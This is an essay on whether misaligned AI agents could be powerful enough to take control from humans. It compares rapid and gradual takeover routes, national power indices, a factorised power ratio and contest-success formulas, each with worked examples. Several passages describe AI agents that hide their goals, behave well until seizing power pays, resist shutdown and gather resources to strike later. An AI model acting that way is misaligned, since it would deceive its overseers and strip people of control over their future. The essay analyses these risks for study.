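# Estimating the Power of Misaligned AI Agents Relative to Humans

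## The argument for existential risk from misaligned AI agents

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will drive humanity to extinction or do comparable, permanent damage to its future. In one of the most discussed scenarios, people build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, the goals turn out to conflict with what people want, and the systems are powerful enough to get their way. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who helped found computing, raised concerns of this kind, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Recent progress in AI has revived these concerns.

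Experts disagree widely about how likely an existential catastrophe is. Some consider extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) concludes that it is hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that there is none. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still quotes this conclusion.

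The argument for existential risk needs a claim about the power of AI agents as well as a claim about their goals. An AI system that wanted to rule the world would pose very little threat if it ran on a single server that its owner could shut down.

### Agents and misalignment

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an AI agent as an AI system that can adaptively perform complex tasks, use tools and interact with its environment to pursue goals with little or no human oversight. Such an agent might create files, act on the web or delegate work to other agents. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses a stricter definition, under which the system must make and execute plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. This excludes a thermostat but includes AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go and models only the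 game. Carlsmith is worried about agents that also have what he calls strategic awareness, meaning that their models of the world are good enough to work out what would happen if they had more computers or if humans tried to turn them off.

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that existing systems were not capable enough to enable loss of control, partly because agents still consistently failed at longer tasks. Agents can now complete longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond that length, so the figure for the best agents of late 2026 is unknown.

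Misalignment is an AI system's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, which is different from incompetence. Carlsmith gives the example of a system built to make money on the stock market. Its designers have a capability problem if it buys the wrong share because it mispredicted the price, and an alignment problem if it has some other aim and pursues that aim well. He compares the capability problem to an employee giving a bad presentation and the alignment problem to an employee stealing from the company. A misaligned AI agent is an AI system that pursues, over many steps, goals that conflict with what its makers or users want.

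Such goals can arise without anybody choosing them. In one experiment that the Safety Report describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned a goal that fitted the training but was not the one the researchers intended. This agent was harmless. More capable agents are a greater worry because money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a capable agent has reason to want them whatever else it wants. This point is central to Carlsmith's account. Unlike spilled nuclear waste, which is hard to clean up but does not resist, such an agent would actively oppose people who tried to correct it.

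### Extinction, takeover and disempowerment

Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that human civilisation could realistically reach. Extinction is the obvious case, but an event can qualify even if people survive it.

Takeover means that AI agents deliberately seize control from humans, by force or otherwise. Disempowerment means that humans as a whole lose the ability to steer their future, whether quickly or gradually, and whether or not they die. A takeover disempowers people, but people could also lose control without one, for instance by handing decisions to AI systems one after another until nobody could take them back. The Safety Report calls this passive loss of control and distinguishes it from active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. Disempowerment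 also does not require a single AI system to rule. Carlsmith gives the example of chimpanzees, which are powerless relative to humans even though no one person or institution governs the world.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) gives the usual reason for calling the outcome a catastrophe even if everyone survives, which is that humanity would lose control over its own future and every human would lose their say in it. One could object that the AI agents would build a good future anyway, perhaps because all sufficiently intelligent minds converge on the right values. Carlsmith thinks "intrinsic rightness" is a bad reason to expect such convergence.

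### The three steps

In 2024, Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set out a careful version of the whole argument on the wiki of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Their page, *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), starts from two assumptions. The first is that humanity will at some point develop superhuman AI, meaning systems that match or beat the best human at nearly every task and clearly surpass everyone at some tasks. The second is that nobody takes special action to reduce the risk. They assume this, without predicting it, to work out what happens by default, so that people can decide whether action is worthwhile. The argument then has the following steps.

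1. At least some superhuman AI systems will probably have goals, in the sense that they systematically choose actions that make some states of the world more likely than others. Goal-directed systems are worth money, because their owners can hand over an objective and leave the details to the machine. Training may also produce them by accident. And a system that has goals but pursues them inconsistently may come under pressure to become more consistent.
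2. Those goals will probably be about as bad for humans as extinction. Nobody has a full description of what any human wants, let alone a procedure for putting it into a machine. Goals that are useful in the short run and ruinous in the long run seem easy to find. Grace and her co-authors offer "increase company.com revenue", which would suit the company until the system gathered enough power to ignore everything else.
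3. If most superhuman AI systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because these systems will control enough of it to get their way.

In the third step, humans can lose control of the future even if no AI agent achieves its goals. The AI systems might satisfy their own goals, or they might only take control from humans and produce a future that nobody wants.

AI Impacts describes the argument as suggestive but not watertight, and gives each step a substantial probability. Other versions break the argument into different steps. Hadshar divides it into capability, misalignment, power-seeking and existential consequences, and lists permanent human disempowerment as a separate claim under the last. Carlsmith also makes disempowerment a separate premise, and warns that the move from seeking power to getting and keeping it is "non-trivial".

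Shorter statements of the argument often omit that move. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how speakers argue about AI risk, records 14 chains of reasoning, from 12 speakers, in which misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity, and another six, from four speakers, in which a gap in intelligence makes AI uncontrollable. In the second pattern, AI surpasses human intelligence, and humans cannot control it or contest its decisions because a much more intelligent entity can predict and exploit less intelligent ones. The claim about AI's power rests entirely on that last premise. *Misalignment or misuse?* simply assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AI system can dominate humanity. That is legitimate in a paper about the trade-off between misalignment and misuse, but it leaves the third step without support.

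### Two routes to control

AI Impacts gives two ways in which the third step could hold, and either would be enough.

On the rapid route, a superhuman AI system destroys humanity in a short time. It might already be intelligent enough to design very powerful technologies and carry out very sophisticated strategies, or it might become so through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster. It would attack because humans oppose its goals and could thwart them. It could succeed if it became radically more capable than humanity in general, or if being only slightly more capable than humans were enough to develop some highly destructive technology.

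On the gradual route, AI systems gain power and resources without a decisive battle, because their greater intelligence makes both easier for them to acquire than for the average human. Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, lists the ordinary means: earning and spending money, investing, forming alliances, persuading people, and acting in politics. She writes that competent AI agents with their own agendas might win "in one crushing step" or "in a trillion small familiar ways".

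A hypothetical example shows how a modest advantage could be enough for AI agents to overtake humans without any conflict. Suppose AI agents control 1 percent of the world's wealth, and their holdings grow 10 percent a year while everyone else's grow 3 percent. They would own more than half of the world's wealth after about 70 years, or after about 20 if their holdings grew 30 percent a year. The example assumes that the gap in growth persists for decades, that governments and courts allow it, and that AI agents own things. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts the last assumption because the systems would probably receive no wages, and the proceeds of their work would go to the humans who own them.

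Carlsmith describes misaligned agents that behave well long after deployment because openly seeking power is not yet worth the risk of getting caught. They stop behaving well when their prospects improve. Such an agent could combine the two routes by gathering resources slowly and striking late.

For both routes, the argument depends on the power ratio, which is the power of the AI agents acting against humans divided by the power of everyone and everything resisting them. Power here means the ability to bring about chosen outcomes, including when others resist. The resisting side includes armies, institutions, tools and any AI systems that remain on the human side. The ratio has to be high enough at the moment of attack on the rapid route, but it can start low on the gradual route if it keeps rising.

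### The quantities inside the third step

Neither route says how large the power ratio would be. Grace treats this as an empirical matter, and most of what it depends on appears somewhere in her objections or in Carlsmith's discussion of how a contest for power might go:

- How many AI workers could run at once? Thinking has until recently come almost entirely from human brains, one to a person. Grace (2026), in *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*, compares the arrival of AI to the industrialisation of that supply. A convenient unit is the digital worker, the amount of running AI that does as much work as one human, on tasks the AI can do at all.
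- How able is each one? The fair opponent is a human with the best available tools, including AI tools, which makes the gap smaller than a contest against an unaided person would suggest.
- What does extra ability buy? In noughts and crosses it buys nothing once both sides play perfectly. Military strategy or persuasion may leave far more room above the best human performance, and nobody knows how much.
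- What could the AI agents do physically? They might take over automated factories, vehicles and weapons, or they might pay, persuade or threaten people to act for them. A world with few robots gives them fewer options.
- How many would act against humans? Some AI systems will have no goals of their own, and some will do what their users ask. Others may be misaligned and still want different things, in which case they might fight each other.
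- How much is enough? Somewhere there is a threshold, a power ratio above which the AI agents would probably prevail. It need not be one. A side that strikes first and in secret may win from a weaker position, while a side that depends on its enemy's power stations may lose from a stronger one.

These quantities are more like factors in a product than terms in a sum. A billion highly capable AI workers add nothing to the threat if none acts against humans, and a thousand hostile ones may matter little if they cannot affect anything outside a data centre.

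### Units of compute

Estimates of the number of AI workers start from the machines that run them, and they use four terms that need explaining.

Compute, short for computational resources, means the chips, software and data centres that AI systems need. Better methods can get more AI work out of the same compute, but the amount of compute still limits how much can be done at once.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as a multiplication. Engineers measure the size of a computation in FLOP and the speed of a machine in FLOP per second.

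A token is the unit in which language models read and write text, usually a short word or a fragment of a longer one. A model produces its output one token at a time, so tokens per second are a rough measure of how fast it works.

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to that of one H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. The unit lets people add up the capacity of machines of different makes and ages, much as horsepower does for engines. One H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second (a one followed by fifteen zeros) in a number format common in AI work. A person doing one sum a second would take about 30 million years to do as many calculations as the chip does in one second.

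## Whether the argument needs numbers

Saying that AI agents would be powerful enough to take control means comparing their power with that of humans. Some people think this comparison requires estimating how much power each side has. Others think a description such as "far more intelligent than any human" is enough to settle it.

AI Impacts thinks estimates are necessary. The first counterargument on its wiki page is that whether the argument works is "a quantitative question, not an analytical one". People can answer an analytical question, such as whether any bachelor is married, by reasoning from definitions. According to the wiki, the answer here depends on facts about the world, such as how few resources AI systems would need to cause destruction.

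### The objection from quantity

Grace illustrated the problem in 2022 with two extreme cases. All AI systems together probably could not take over the world if they were only slightly more capable than John von Neumann, a famously brilliant twentieth-century mathematician, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million present-day human civilisations. A system slightly more capable than von Neumann is already superhuman, or close to it, so the word "superhuman" could describe either case.

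They differ by a factor of 8 × 10^15, or nearly sixteen powers of ten, if a civilisation counts as eight billion people and von Neumann counts as one. Headcount is a crude measure of power, but on any measure the answer could change from no to yes anywhere within a very wide range.

Grace thinks people overlook this range because they confuse what a person can do with what a society can do. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people and several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with von Neumann among them. Someone who expects an AI system slightly smarter than a person to design even better weapons by itself is therefore wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand. This is a good objection to stories about a single AI system, but it is weaker against a hundred thousand copies of that system, which is why Holden Karnofsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, starts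 from the number of copies that the available computers could run.

Grace also describes how things might go if the quantity of thinking did matter. In this scenario, advanced AI at first does a lot of thinking, but only a minuscule fraction of the world's total. Much of that thinking isn't directed at any goal, and most of the rest goes into work that people assigned, which leaves too little scheming for AI to gain much power quickly. After several decades AI does most of the world's thinking, but by then people have long experience of dealing with its attempts to gain power. Grace accepts that AI would presumably reach that point if people kept building hardware. Her objection is mainly about how soon it would happen and what people would learn in the meantime.

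How much power an AI system has also affects whether it would want to take over, because getting control of everything takes a lot of effort. Grace points out that she would like some good romance, but taking over the universe is not the best way to find it. Takeover would presumably be easier for an AI system than for her, but she asks whether it would be enough easier to turn a laughable plan into obviously the best one. If she is right, a low power ratio protects people in two ways, because attempts would tend to fail and a competent agent would see little reason to make one.

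### The case for a qualitative claim

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that superintelligence would make the exact size of the gap in power between AI and humans irrelevant. In a 2024 statement quoted by AI Impacts, Yudkowsky says the danger comes from AI that is very good at predicting the world and choosing actions that steer it. That argument might not need numbers. Someone watching a beginner play a world chess champion can name the winner without knowing either player's rating or being able to predict a single move.

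However, the spectator can do this because the gap is huge, and the dispute is about whether the gap between AI agents and humanity would be huge. If "superintelligence" means a system that could defeat all of humanity, it would certainly be powerful enough, but somebody still has to show that people will build one. If it means a system that thinks better than any individual person, people may well build one, but a system slightly better than von Neumann would qualify, and Grace thinks it would probably lose. Showing that the weaker kind is coming and that the stronger kind would win doesn't show that the system people build would win.

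In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) makes a similar point about Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*. Both imagine AI systems that are radically more capable than humans and have goals that span vast stretches of space and time. Bales agrees that the case for expecting human disempowerment is relatively strong if those assumptions hold, but he finds the existing arguments for them speculative.

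Carlsmith observes that humans have far more control over the world than chimpanzees or mice do, and that intelligence seems to be a large part of the reason. He concludes that building agents more intelligent than humans looks dangerous. Nobody had to measure the gap between humans and chimpanzees to know which species would prevail. But chimpanzees and mice did not build humans, and they cannot inspect, retrain or switch off humans. Humans have also not managed to keep mice out of their kitchens, despite being more intelligent. Carlsmith's own argument does not assume that greater intelligence guarantees dominance, since it includes a separate premise about disempowerment.

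Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, give the most detailed defence of the qualitative claim, and they base it on a trend in AI capability rather than on a specific amount. They agree that it is unclear how much risk would come from AI that is only "somewhat more capable" than the best human, but argue that people will keep building more capable systems until some can disempower humanity. One reason is that people want very hard things, such as preventing all diseases, and another is competition. An AI system that places advertisements well enough to win an election stops being good enough once the other party has one too, so the task keeps getting harder. They expect that people will eventually want AI systems to do things harder than disempowering humanity, and that a system able to do those things will be dangerous if it is misaligned.

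If Jenner and Treutlein are right, nobody needs to know how powerful the first superhuman systems will be. But their argument assumes that AI agents' power will grow faster than that of anyone who might resist them. A reader objected in the comments that people will get better at controlling AI systems as they gain experience, and may use some AI systems to control others. One of the two authors replied that AI would probably improve much faster than people's ability to deal with it, and that the real disagreement was about using AI against AI. Neither the reader nor the author estimated how fast any of these abilities would improve.

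Jenner and Treutlein acknowledge that they do not discuss when the catastrophe might happen. They say that AI will be better at taking over the world than humans are at defending it, and guess that most of their readers agree, without arguing the point further. They also think that any task hard enough to make the world permanently safe from AI would be dangerous to give to an AI system, but admit that this belief rests on "fuzzy intuitions rather than on crisp quantitative arguments".

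### How much power the premises assume

Other versions of the argument set the amount of power by definition. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) analyses an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The paper defines "extremely powerful" systems as those with the kind of capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. It counts humanity as not surviving if it goes extinct, if its population falls drastically for thousands of years, or if people can no longer make meaningful choices. The first premise therefore covers the whole question of whether AI agents would be strong enough.

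They support that premise in two ways. AI systems might improve other AI systems until they are superintelligent. Or millions of human-level AI systems could be enough, without superintelligence, if people had put them in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons. They call this "supernumerosity", but five million such systems would add less than a tenth of one percent to the number of human-level minds in the world. The scenario is frightening because people have already given the systems that control, and anyone defending it has to explain why people would do so.

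Cappelen and colleagues also ask whether humanity survives for a few thousand years, which gives the first premise a long time to come true and makes it much easier to accept. Some sceptics doubt that larger language models will ever reach human-level intelligence. Cappelen and colleagues reply that this doubt may apply more to the next few decades than to the next few millennia.

*The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* sets a tighter deadline of 2100. Its first premise is that AI systems capable of disempowering humanity are a practical possibility by then, given how fast AI is advancing and what current systems can already do. The paper concludes that such a system will succeed if it tries. This follows only if "capable" means able to win against whatever resistance people put up. In a weaker sense, a challenger is capable of knocking out the heavyweight champion even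 though he usually doesn't. Fast progress is good evidence that AI systems will be capable in this weaker sense, but it much less clearly shows that they will be capable in the stronger one.

Bales mostly grants that AI systems will seek and acquire substantial power, and asks whether humans would then lose theirs. He concludes that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment require extremely strong AI. He lists conditions that would put AI agents in a strong position, including being much more capable than humans at a range of relevant tasks, outnumbering humans, and being voluntarily given a lot of power by humans. He also notes that AI agents might prefer trade to force, because people would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled.

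Bales also finds a case in which more AI power reduces one danger. AI agents might want power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. They would have to be strong enough to control people but weak enough to need or fear them. He calls this range the "Goldilocks zone" and says it may not exist. Above it, AI agents would have little reason to control anyone, though they might still ruin people by taking the resources they live on.

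### "Powerful enough" is an inequality

The disputed claim is that the power ratio, R, is greater than the threshold, T. People can often be sure that one quantity is greater than another without knowing either precisely. Anyone can tell that a lorry is heavier than a bicycle without weighing them. If the lowest believable value of R is above the highest believable value of T, the AI agents are powerful enough, and better estimates would not change that conclusion. Someone who thinks that humans are safe can use the same reasoning by showing that the highest believable value of R is below the lowest believable value of T.

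How far apart do the estimates have to be? The following calculation is a hypothetical illustration with invented numbers, and none of the authors above proposed it. Suppose that R and T are each uncertain by a factor of ten, in the sense that there are about two chances in three that the true value lies between a tenth of the central estimate and ten times the central estimate. More exactly, the base-10 logarithms of R and T follow independent normal distributions (bell curves), each with a standard deviation of 1. Let d be the number of powers of ten by which the central estimate of R exceeds the central estimate of T. The difference between the two logarithms then has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), which is about 1.41, so

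P(R > T) = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with R and T each uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

| Central estimate of the power ratio, compared with the threshold | Chance that the ratio exceeds the threshold, if each is uncertain by a factor of 10 | The same, if each is uncertain by a factor of 100 |
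|---|---|---|
| 100 times lower | 8% | 24% |
| 10 times lower | 24% | 36% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times higher | 76% | 64% |
| 100 times higher | 92% | 76% |
| 1,000 times higher | 98% | 86% |
| 10,000 times higher | 99.8% | 92% |

Here, a tenfold advantage still leaves about one chance in four that the AI agents are not powerful enough. That chance falls almost to zero with a ten-thousandfold advantage and the smaller uncertainty.

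Better estimates therefore matter a lot in the middle of the table and very little at the bottom. Suppose the central estimate of R is ten times the threshold, and research narrows both uncertainties from a factor of ten to a factor of about three. If the central estimates stay the same, the chance that R exceeds the threshold rises from 76 to 92 percent. If they move, the answer could easily reverse. When the central estimate is ten thousand times the threshold, the same research could hardly raise the chance at all. So the disagreement over whether a qualitative claim is enough is itself about rough quantities. People who think it is enough believe the truth lies near the bottom of the table, while Grace's objection has force if it lies near the middle.

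The calculation has two weaknesses. First, it treats errors about R and T as independent, and they may not be. Someone who overestimates the harm that a small group of attackers can do will probably set R too high and T too low, which makes the true uncertainty larger than the table assumes. Second, it uses a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which rules out R being zero, although R could be zero. If there is a 10 percent chance that no AI agents act against humans, the chance that they are powerful enough to win cannot exceed 90 percent, however lopsided the contest would otherwise be.

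### Which versions need numbers

Claims about the first capable systems need numbers most. Unless AI power jumps suddenly, the ratio has to pass through the middle of the table, and the first AI agents that could seriously challenge humans will be somewhere in that range. How long the ratio stays there depends on how fast it grows. If it rises tenfold every year, it takes four years to go from a hundred times below the threshold to a hundred times above it. At tenfold every decade, the same rise takes forty years, which gives people much longer to learn from attempts that fail. Grace notes that showing AI will help to improve AI does not establish which rate to expect, since feedback loops can run at very different speeds and technology has long helped to improve technology.

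A claim about eventual systems requires only that the ratio keeps rising and does not level off below the threshold. In *Why They Disagree*, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who expects catastrophe, argues that permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible because it would be like keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a hundred years or more. This argument does not require an estimate of anyone's power. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, expects that advances will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive advantage, and that people will have AI assistants at least as smart as the AI systems that try to manipulate them. If so, the resisting side would grow along with the attackers, and the ratio might never reach the threshold. The two agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast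 capability will arrive, which is a question about quantities of AI, and about whether people could recover from failures, which is not.

If AI agents attempt a rapid takeover when the ratio is too low, they may lose and alert everyone. Anyone who predicts a rapid takeover therefore has to estimate the ratio at the moment of attack, or show that it would be so high that no estimate is needed.

For gradual loss of control, rates of change matter more than the ratio on any given day. In April 2026, Grace argued that AI will change who controls the world's supply of thinking. The head of a large company might indirectly control the output of a million brains, but the employees still use some of their thinking to follow politics, bargain and look after their own interests. AI lowers the price of thinking and lets a few actors accumulate it. Companies are also turning AI systems into agents, whose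 values may be unlike those of any human. Grace doubts that any one of these changes would be an extinction risk, but she worries that they come together, so that the new agents end up with most of the new thinking.

In a second post two days later, Grace argued that people would then lose all the ordinary routes to power at once. Unemployment would be the easiest part to notice, and she finds it implausible that humans could be unemployable and still do well in politics. She calls deliberate extermination "a pretty wild corner case" of using competence to get one's way.

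This sounds more confident than her objections of 2022, when she doubted that greater intelligence would always win out over other advantages. That is partly because in 2026 she was discussing AI that can do everything better than humans. Once such AI exists and acts for itself, it takes little measurement to see which way power would move, but it is harder to say how fast it would move and where it would stop. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who expects gradual disempowerment, admitted in an interview with Robert Wiblin that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would not keep some small income forever. He thinks life might be comfortable for a long time, and that the frightening phase would come once growth had made some basic resource scarce again. Life could be comfortable because, if the economy grows a thousandfold and the human share falls to 1 percent, humans still have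 ten times as much as the whole world has today. They would be far richer but might have almost no say, so how bad the outcome is depends on what the AI agents do with the other 99 percent.

The power ratio may also be the wrong thing to estimate for one kind of gradual catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts open takeover with a slow accumulation of damage, in which AI weakens economic and political structures until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. No AI agent has to defeat anybody in that case, so how fragile society has become matters more than the power ratio.

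Finally, it is much easier to show that AI agents could be powerful enough than that they probably would be. Even in the top row of the table, where the central estimate of the ratio is a hundred times below the threshold, the chance is 8 percent, which is a lot if the result could be extinction. Someone who wants to dismiss the danger needs numbers too. With each quantity uncertain by a factor of ten, the central estimate has to be about 23,000 times below the threshold before the chance falls to one in a thousand. For 95 percent confidence that the AI agents are powerful enough, it has to be about 200 times above the threshold, and whether they would have bad goals is a separate question. Grace reached a similar position in 2022 without this kind of calculation. She thought that enough of the uncertainties might resolve in dangerous directions to make existential risk a reasonable concern,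 but did not see how anyone could come to think an existential catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

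## How power is measured and how it decides a conflict

Estimating a power ratio starts with deciding what to count. Political scientists have mostly counted resources, such as soldiers, money and factories, because governments publish statistics about them. But resources matter only because they help an actor get its way, and an actor with many resources can still lose.

### Resources and getting one's way

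The best-known definition of power comes from the political scientist Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957). Under his definition, one actor has power over another to the extent that it can change what the other does. Someone who stands on a street corner and orders drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, even if they all comply, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman who makes them turn does have power over them.

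Dahl measures the amount of power as a difference between two probabilities:

M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the chance that B does a certain thing if A intervenes, and p₂ is the chance that B does it if A does not. Suppose a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99% chance if his professor threatens to fail him. The professor's power over the student's holiday reading is then 0.98. M can also be negative. If an attempted takeover by AI agents made people shut down systems they would otherwise have left running, the agents' power over that decision would be negative.

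Dahl calls the resources an actor can draw on the base of its power, and he describes this base as inert. A president's right to appoint judges changes nobody's vote until the president offers or withholds an appointment. Computers and AI workers are a base in this sense. Estimating the power of AI agents therefore requires working out what they could make people do with these resources.

Dahl also requires some connection between the two actors, which an AI system on an isolated server would lack. He warns that the person who appears to hold power can be different from the person who actually holds it. He imagines a company whose top officials always follow the president's orders, but the head of sales first suggested every order. An AI system that drafted all of a minister's decisions could be in the same position as the head of sales, and counting its resources would not reveal this.

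Comparing the power of two actors is harder. Dahl could get ten students to attend a Friday afternoon exam, and the New Haven police could get about half of the students parked near his office to move their cars on time. He thought nobody could say which of them had more power without treating the two cases as comparable. The power ratio avoids some of this difficulty because it concerns a single contest over who controls the future. It is closer to the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power, quoted in Who Rules America's *Studying Power*, as the chance of realising one's will even against the resistance of others.

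### Indices of national power

Measuring M requires knowing what would have happened without the intervention. *The Balance of Power and War*, a textbook chapter, calls this almost impossible for countries, so researchers measure resources instead. Most use the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which averages a country's shares of the world's military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, population and urban population. A country with a tenth of each would score 0.1.

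*Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) found that comparing two countries' CINC scores, the standard way to compare their capabilities, is barely better than random guessing at predicting how military disputes end. Using machine learning to combine the same underlying data differently produced a score that predicted outcomes about ten times better. So the data contain useful information about who will win, but averaging them into CINC loses much of it.

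Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, objects instead that most indices count what a country has without subtracting what it needs to keep itself going. In the Opium Wars, China's economy and defence budget were more than twice the size of Britain's, and its army of 800,000 faced a British force of 7,000, but Britain won. Beckley attributes this to China's far higher costs for production, welfare and security, which left it with less to fight with. He measures power as gross domestic product (GDP) multiplied by GDP per head. A country with half its rival's GDP and a tenth of its rival's population has five times the GDP per head, so it would score 1/2 × 5 = 2.5 times as high. This measure puts Britain far ahead of China, but one famous case is much weaker evidence than Carroll and Kenkel's comparison across many disputes.

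Neither index works for an actor with a great deal of labour and no territory. Suppose AI agents used 12 percent of the world's energy and had no soldiers, steelworks, cities or military budget. Their CINC score would be 0.02, however capable they were. The other index uses GDP per head, which is undefined for an actor with no population. If each digital worker counted as a person, running more copies would lower the AI agents' score unless the copies produced enough to make up for it.

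Beckley's idea of subtracting costs is more useful than his formula. AI workers need chips and electricity instead of food, schools and pensions. Agents hiding their goals would also have to keep doing their jobs. If a million hostile digital workers spent 95 percent of their effort on assigned work and avoiding suspicion, they would have the labour of only 50,000 left for a takeover.

### A formal measure of power

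Turner and his co-authors measure power without referring to countries or people at all. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define it as the average ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They work with Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds made of a fixed set of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the action determines, sometimes with an element of chance, which state comes next. A goal is a function that assigns a reward to every state. The power of a state s is

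POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − r(s)]

where V* is the most reward that an agent could collect starting from s, r(s) is the reward for s itself, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over many possible goals. The formula subtracts r(s) because the agent did not choose where it started.

Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the one with the higher reward, which averages 2/3. With ten states to choose from, POWER rises to 10/11, or about 0.91, and with a hundred it is about 0.99.

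Turner and colleagues prove that in worlds with certain symmetries, including many in which the agent can be shut down, most goals make it optimal to keep options open. They prove this for agents that act optimally, and leave it to later work to extend the theory to systems that learn from training. The result helps explain why AI agents might seek power, but it is little help in estimating the power ratio. Their measure, POWER, levels off near 1, so dividing one agent's POWER by another's would reveal little about which would win. The formula also treats the people who resist as part of the agent's world, so anyone using it has to know beforehand how those people would respond.

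### Breaking AI power into factors

A more practical approach is to estimate the inputs separately and multiply them:

Power of the hostile AI agents = N × A × h × e

N is the number of digital workers running, and A is each worker's ability compared with that of a human who has the best available tools. The hostile share, h, is the fraction of the world's running AI that is misaligned, acts on its misalignment and coordinates. Physical effect, e, is how much of their labour AI agents can turn into real-world results through machines, money or people. An e of 1 means an AI worker can do as much with its plans as a person with hands, a bank account and legal standing.

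The power ratio, R, is this product divided by the power of everyone who resists. In an example with invented numbers, a billion digital workers, each three times as able as a human, with a hostile share of 10 percent and a physical effect of 0.1, have the power of 30 million people. If 35 million people resist them, in armies, police forces and engineering departments, R is about 0.86. If 40 percent of the AI workers also help the humans, and are no better at affecting the physical world than the hostile ones, they add the power of 120 million people and R falls to about 0.19. In this example, which side the other AI systems take matters more than whether the hostile ones are two or three times as able as humans.

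If each of the four factors is uncertain by a factor of ten, and the errors are independent, their product, R, is uncertain by a factor of a hundred. With that much uncertainty about R alone, there would be about a 30% chance that the AI agents are not powerful enough, even if the central estimate were ten times the threshold.

Multiplication also assumes that twice as many workers can make up for half the ability. This is roughly true for copying out documents, but not for chess, where a thousand average players working together cannot match one champion. An AI system that works ten times as fast as a person already counts as ten digital workers, so counting its speed again under ability would make the estimate too high.

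### From a power ratio to a chance of winning

Economists who study conflict often turn relative power into a probability with a formula called a contest success function. A common version is

Chance of winning = R^m / (1 + R^m)

where m sets how much an advantage in power matters. When m is low, luck plays a large part and the weaker side often wins. When m is high, the stronger side nearly always wins.

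| Power ratio | Chance of winning if m = 0.5 | If m = 1 | If m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 24% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 33% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 59% | 67% | 80% |
| 10 | 76% | 91% | 99% |

AI agents with a tenth of the power of those resisting them could therefore have a one in four or a one in a hundred chance of winning, depending on m. Nobody knows the right value of m for a contest between humans and AI agents, and the record of human disputes doesn't settle it. If CINC scores barely predict who wins, m looks very low when they are used to measure power. But Carroll and Kenkel made better predictions from the same data, which suggests that m looks low largely because CINC is a bad measure, and that luck matters less than it seems.

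The formula also sets the threshold at 1, meaning that each side has an even chance of winning when their power is equal. Replacing the 1 in the formula with T^m allows for a different threshold, T. If a surprise attack lowered the threshold to 0.2, AI agents with a power ratio of 0.1 would have a 20 percent chance of winning when m is 2, up from 1 percent.

Lanchester's square law comes from a model of battle rather than from a formula for odds. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked it out around the time of the First World War for armies that shoot at each other from a distance. Every soldier can fire at any enemy, so each side loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies times their quality:

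dx/dt = −b × y and dy/dt = −a × x

Here x and y are the sizes of the two armies, and a and b are the rates at which one soldier in each army puts enemies out of action. These equations imply that a × x² − b × y² stays constant during the battle. The army with the larger product of quality (a or b) and size squared therefore wins. Size is squared because a larger army both fires more and spreads the enemy's fire over more soldiers.

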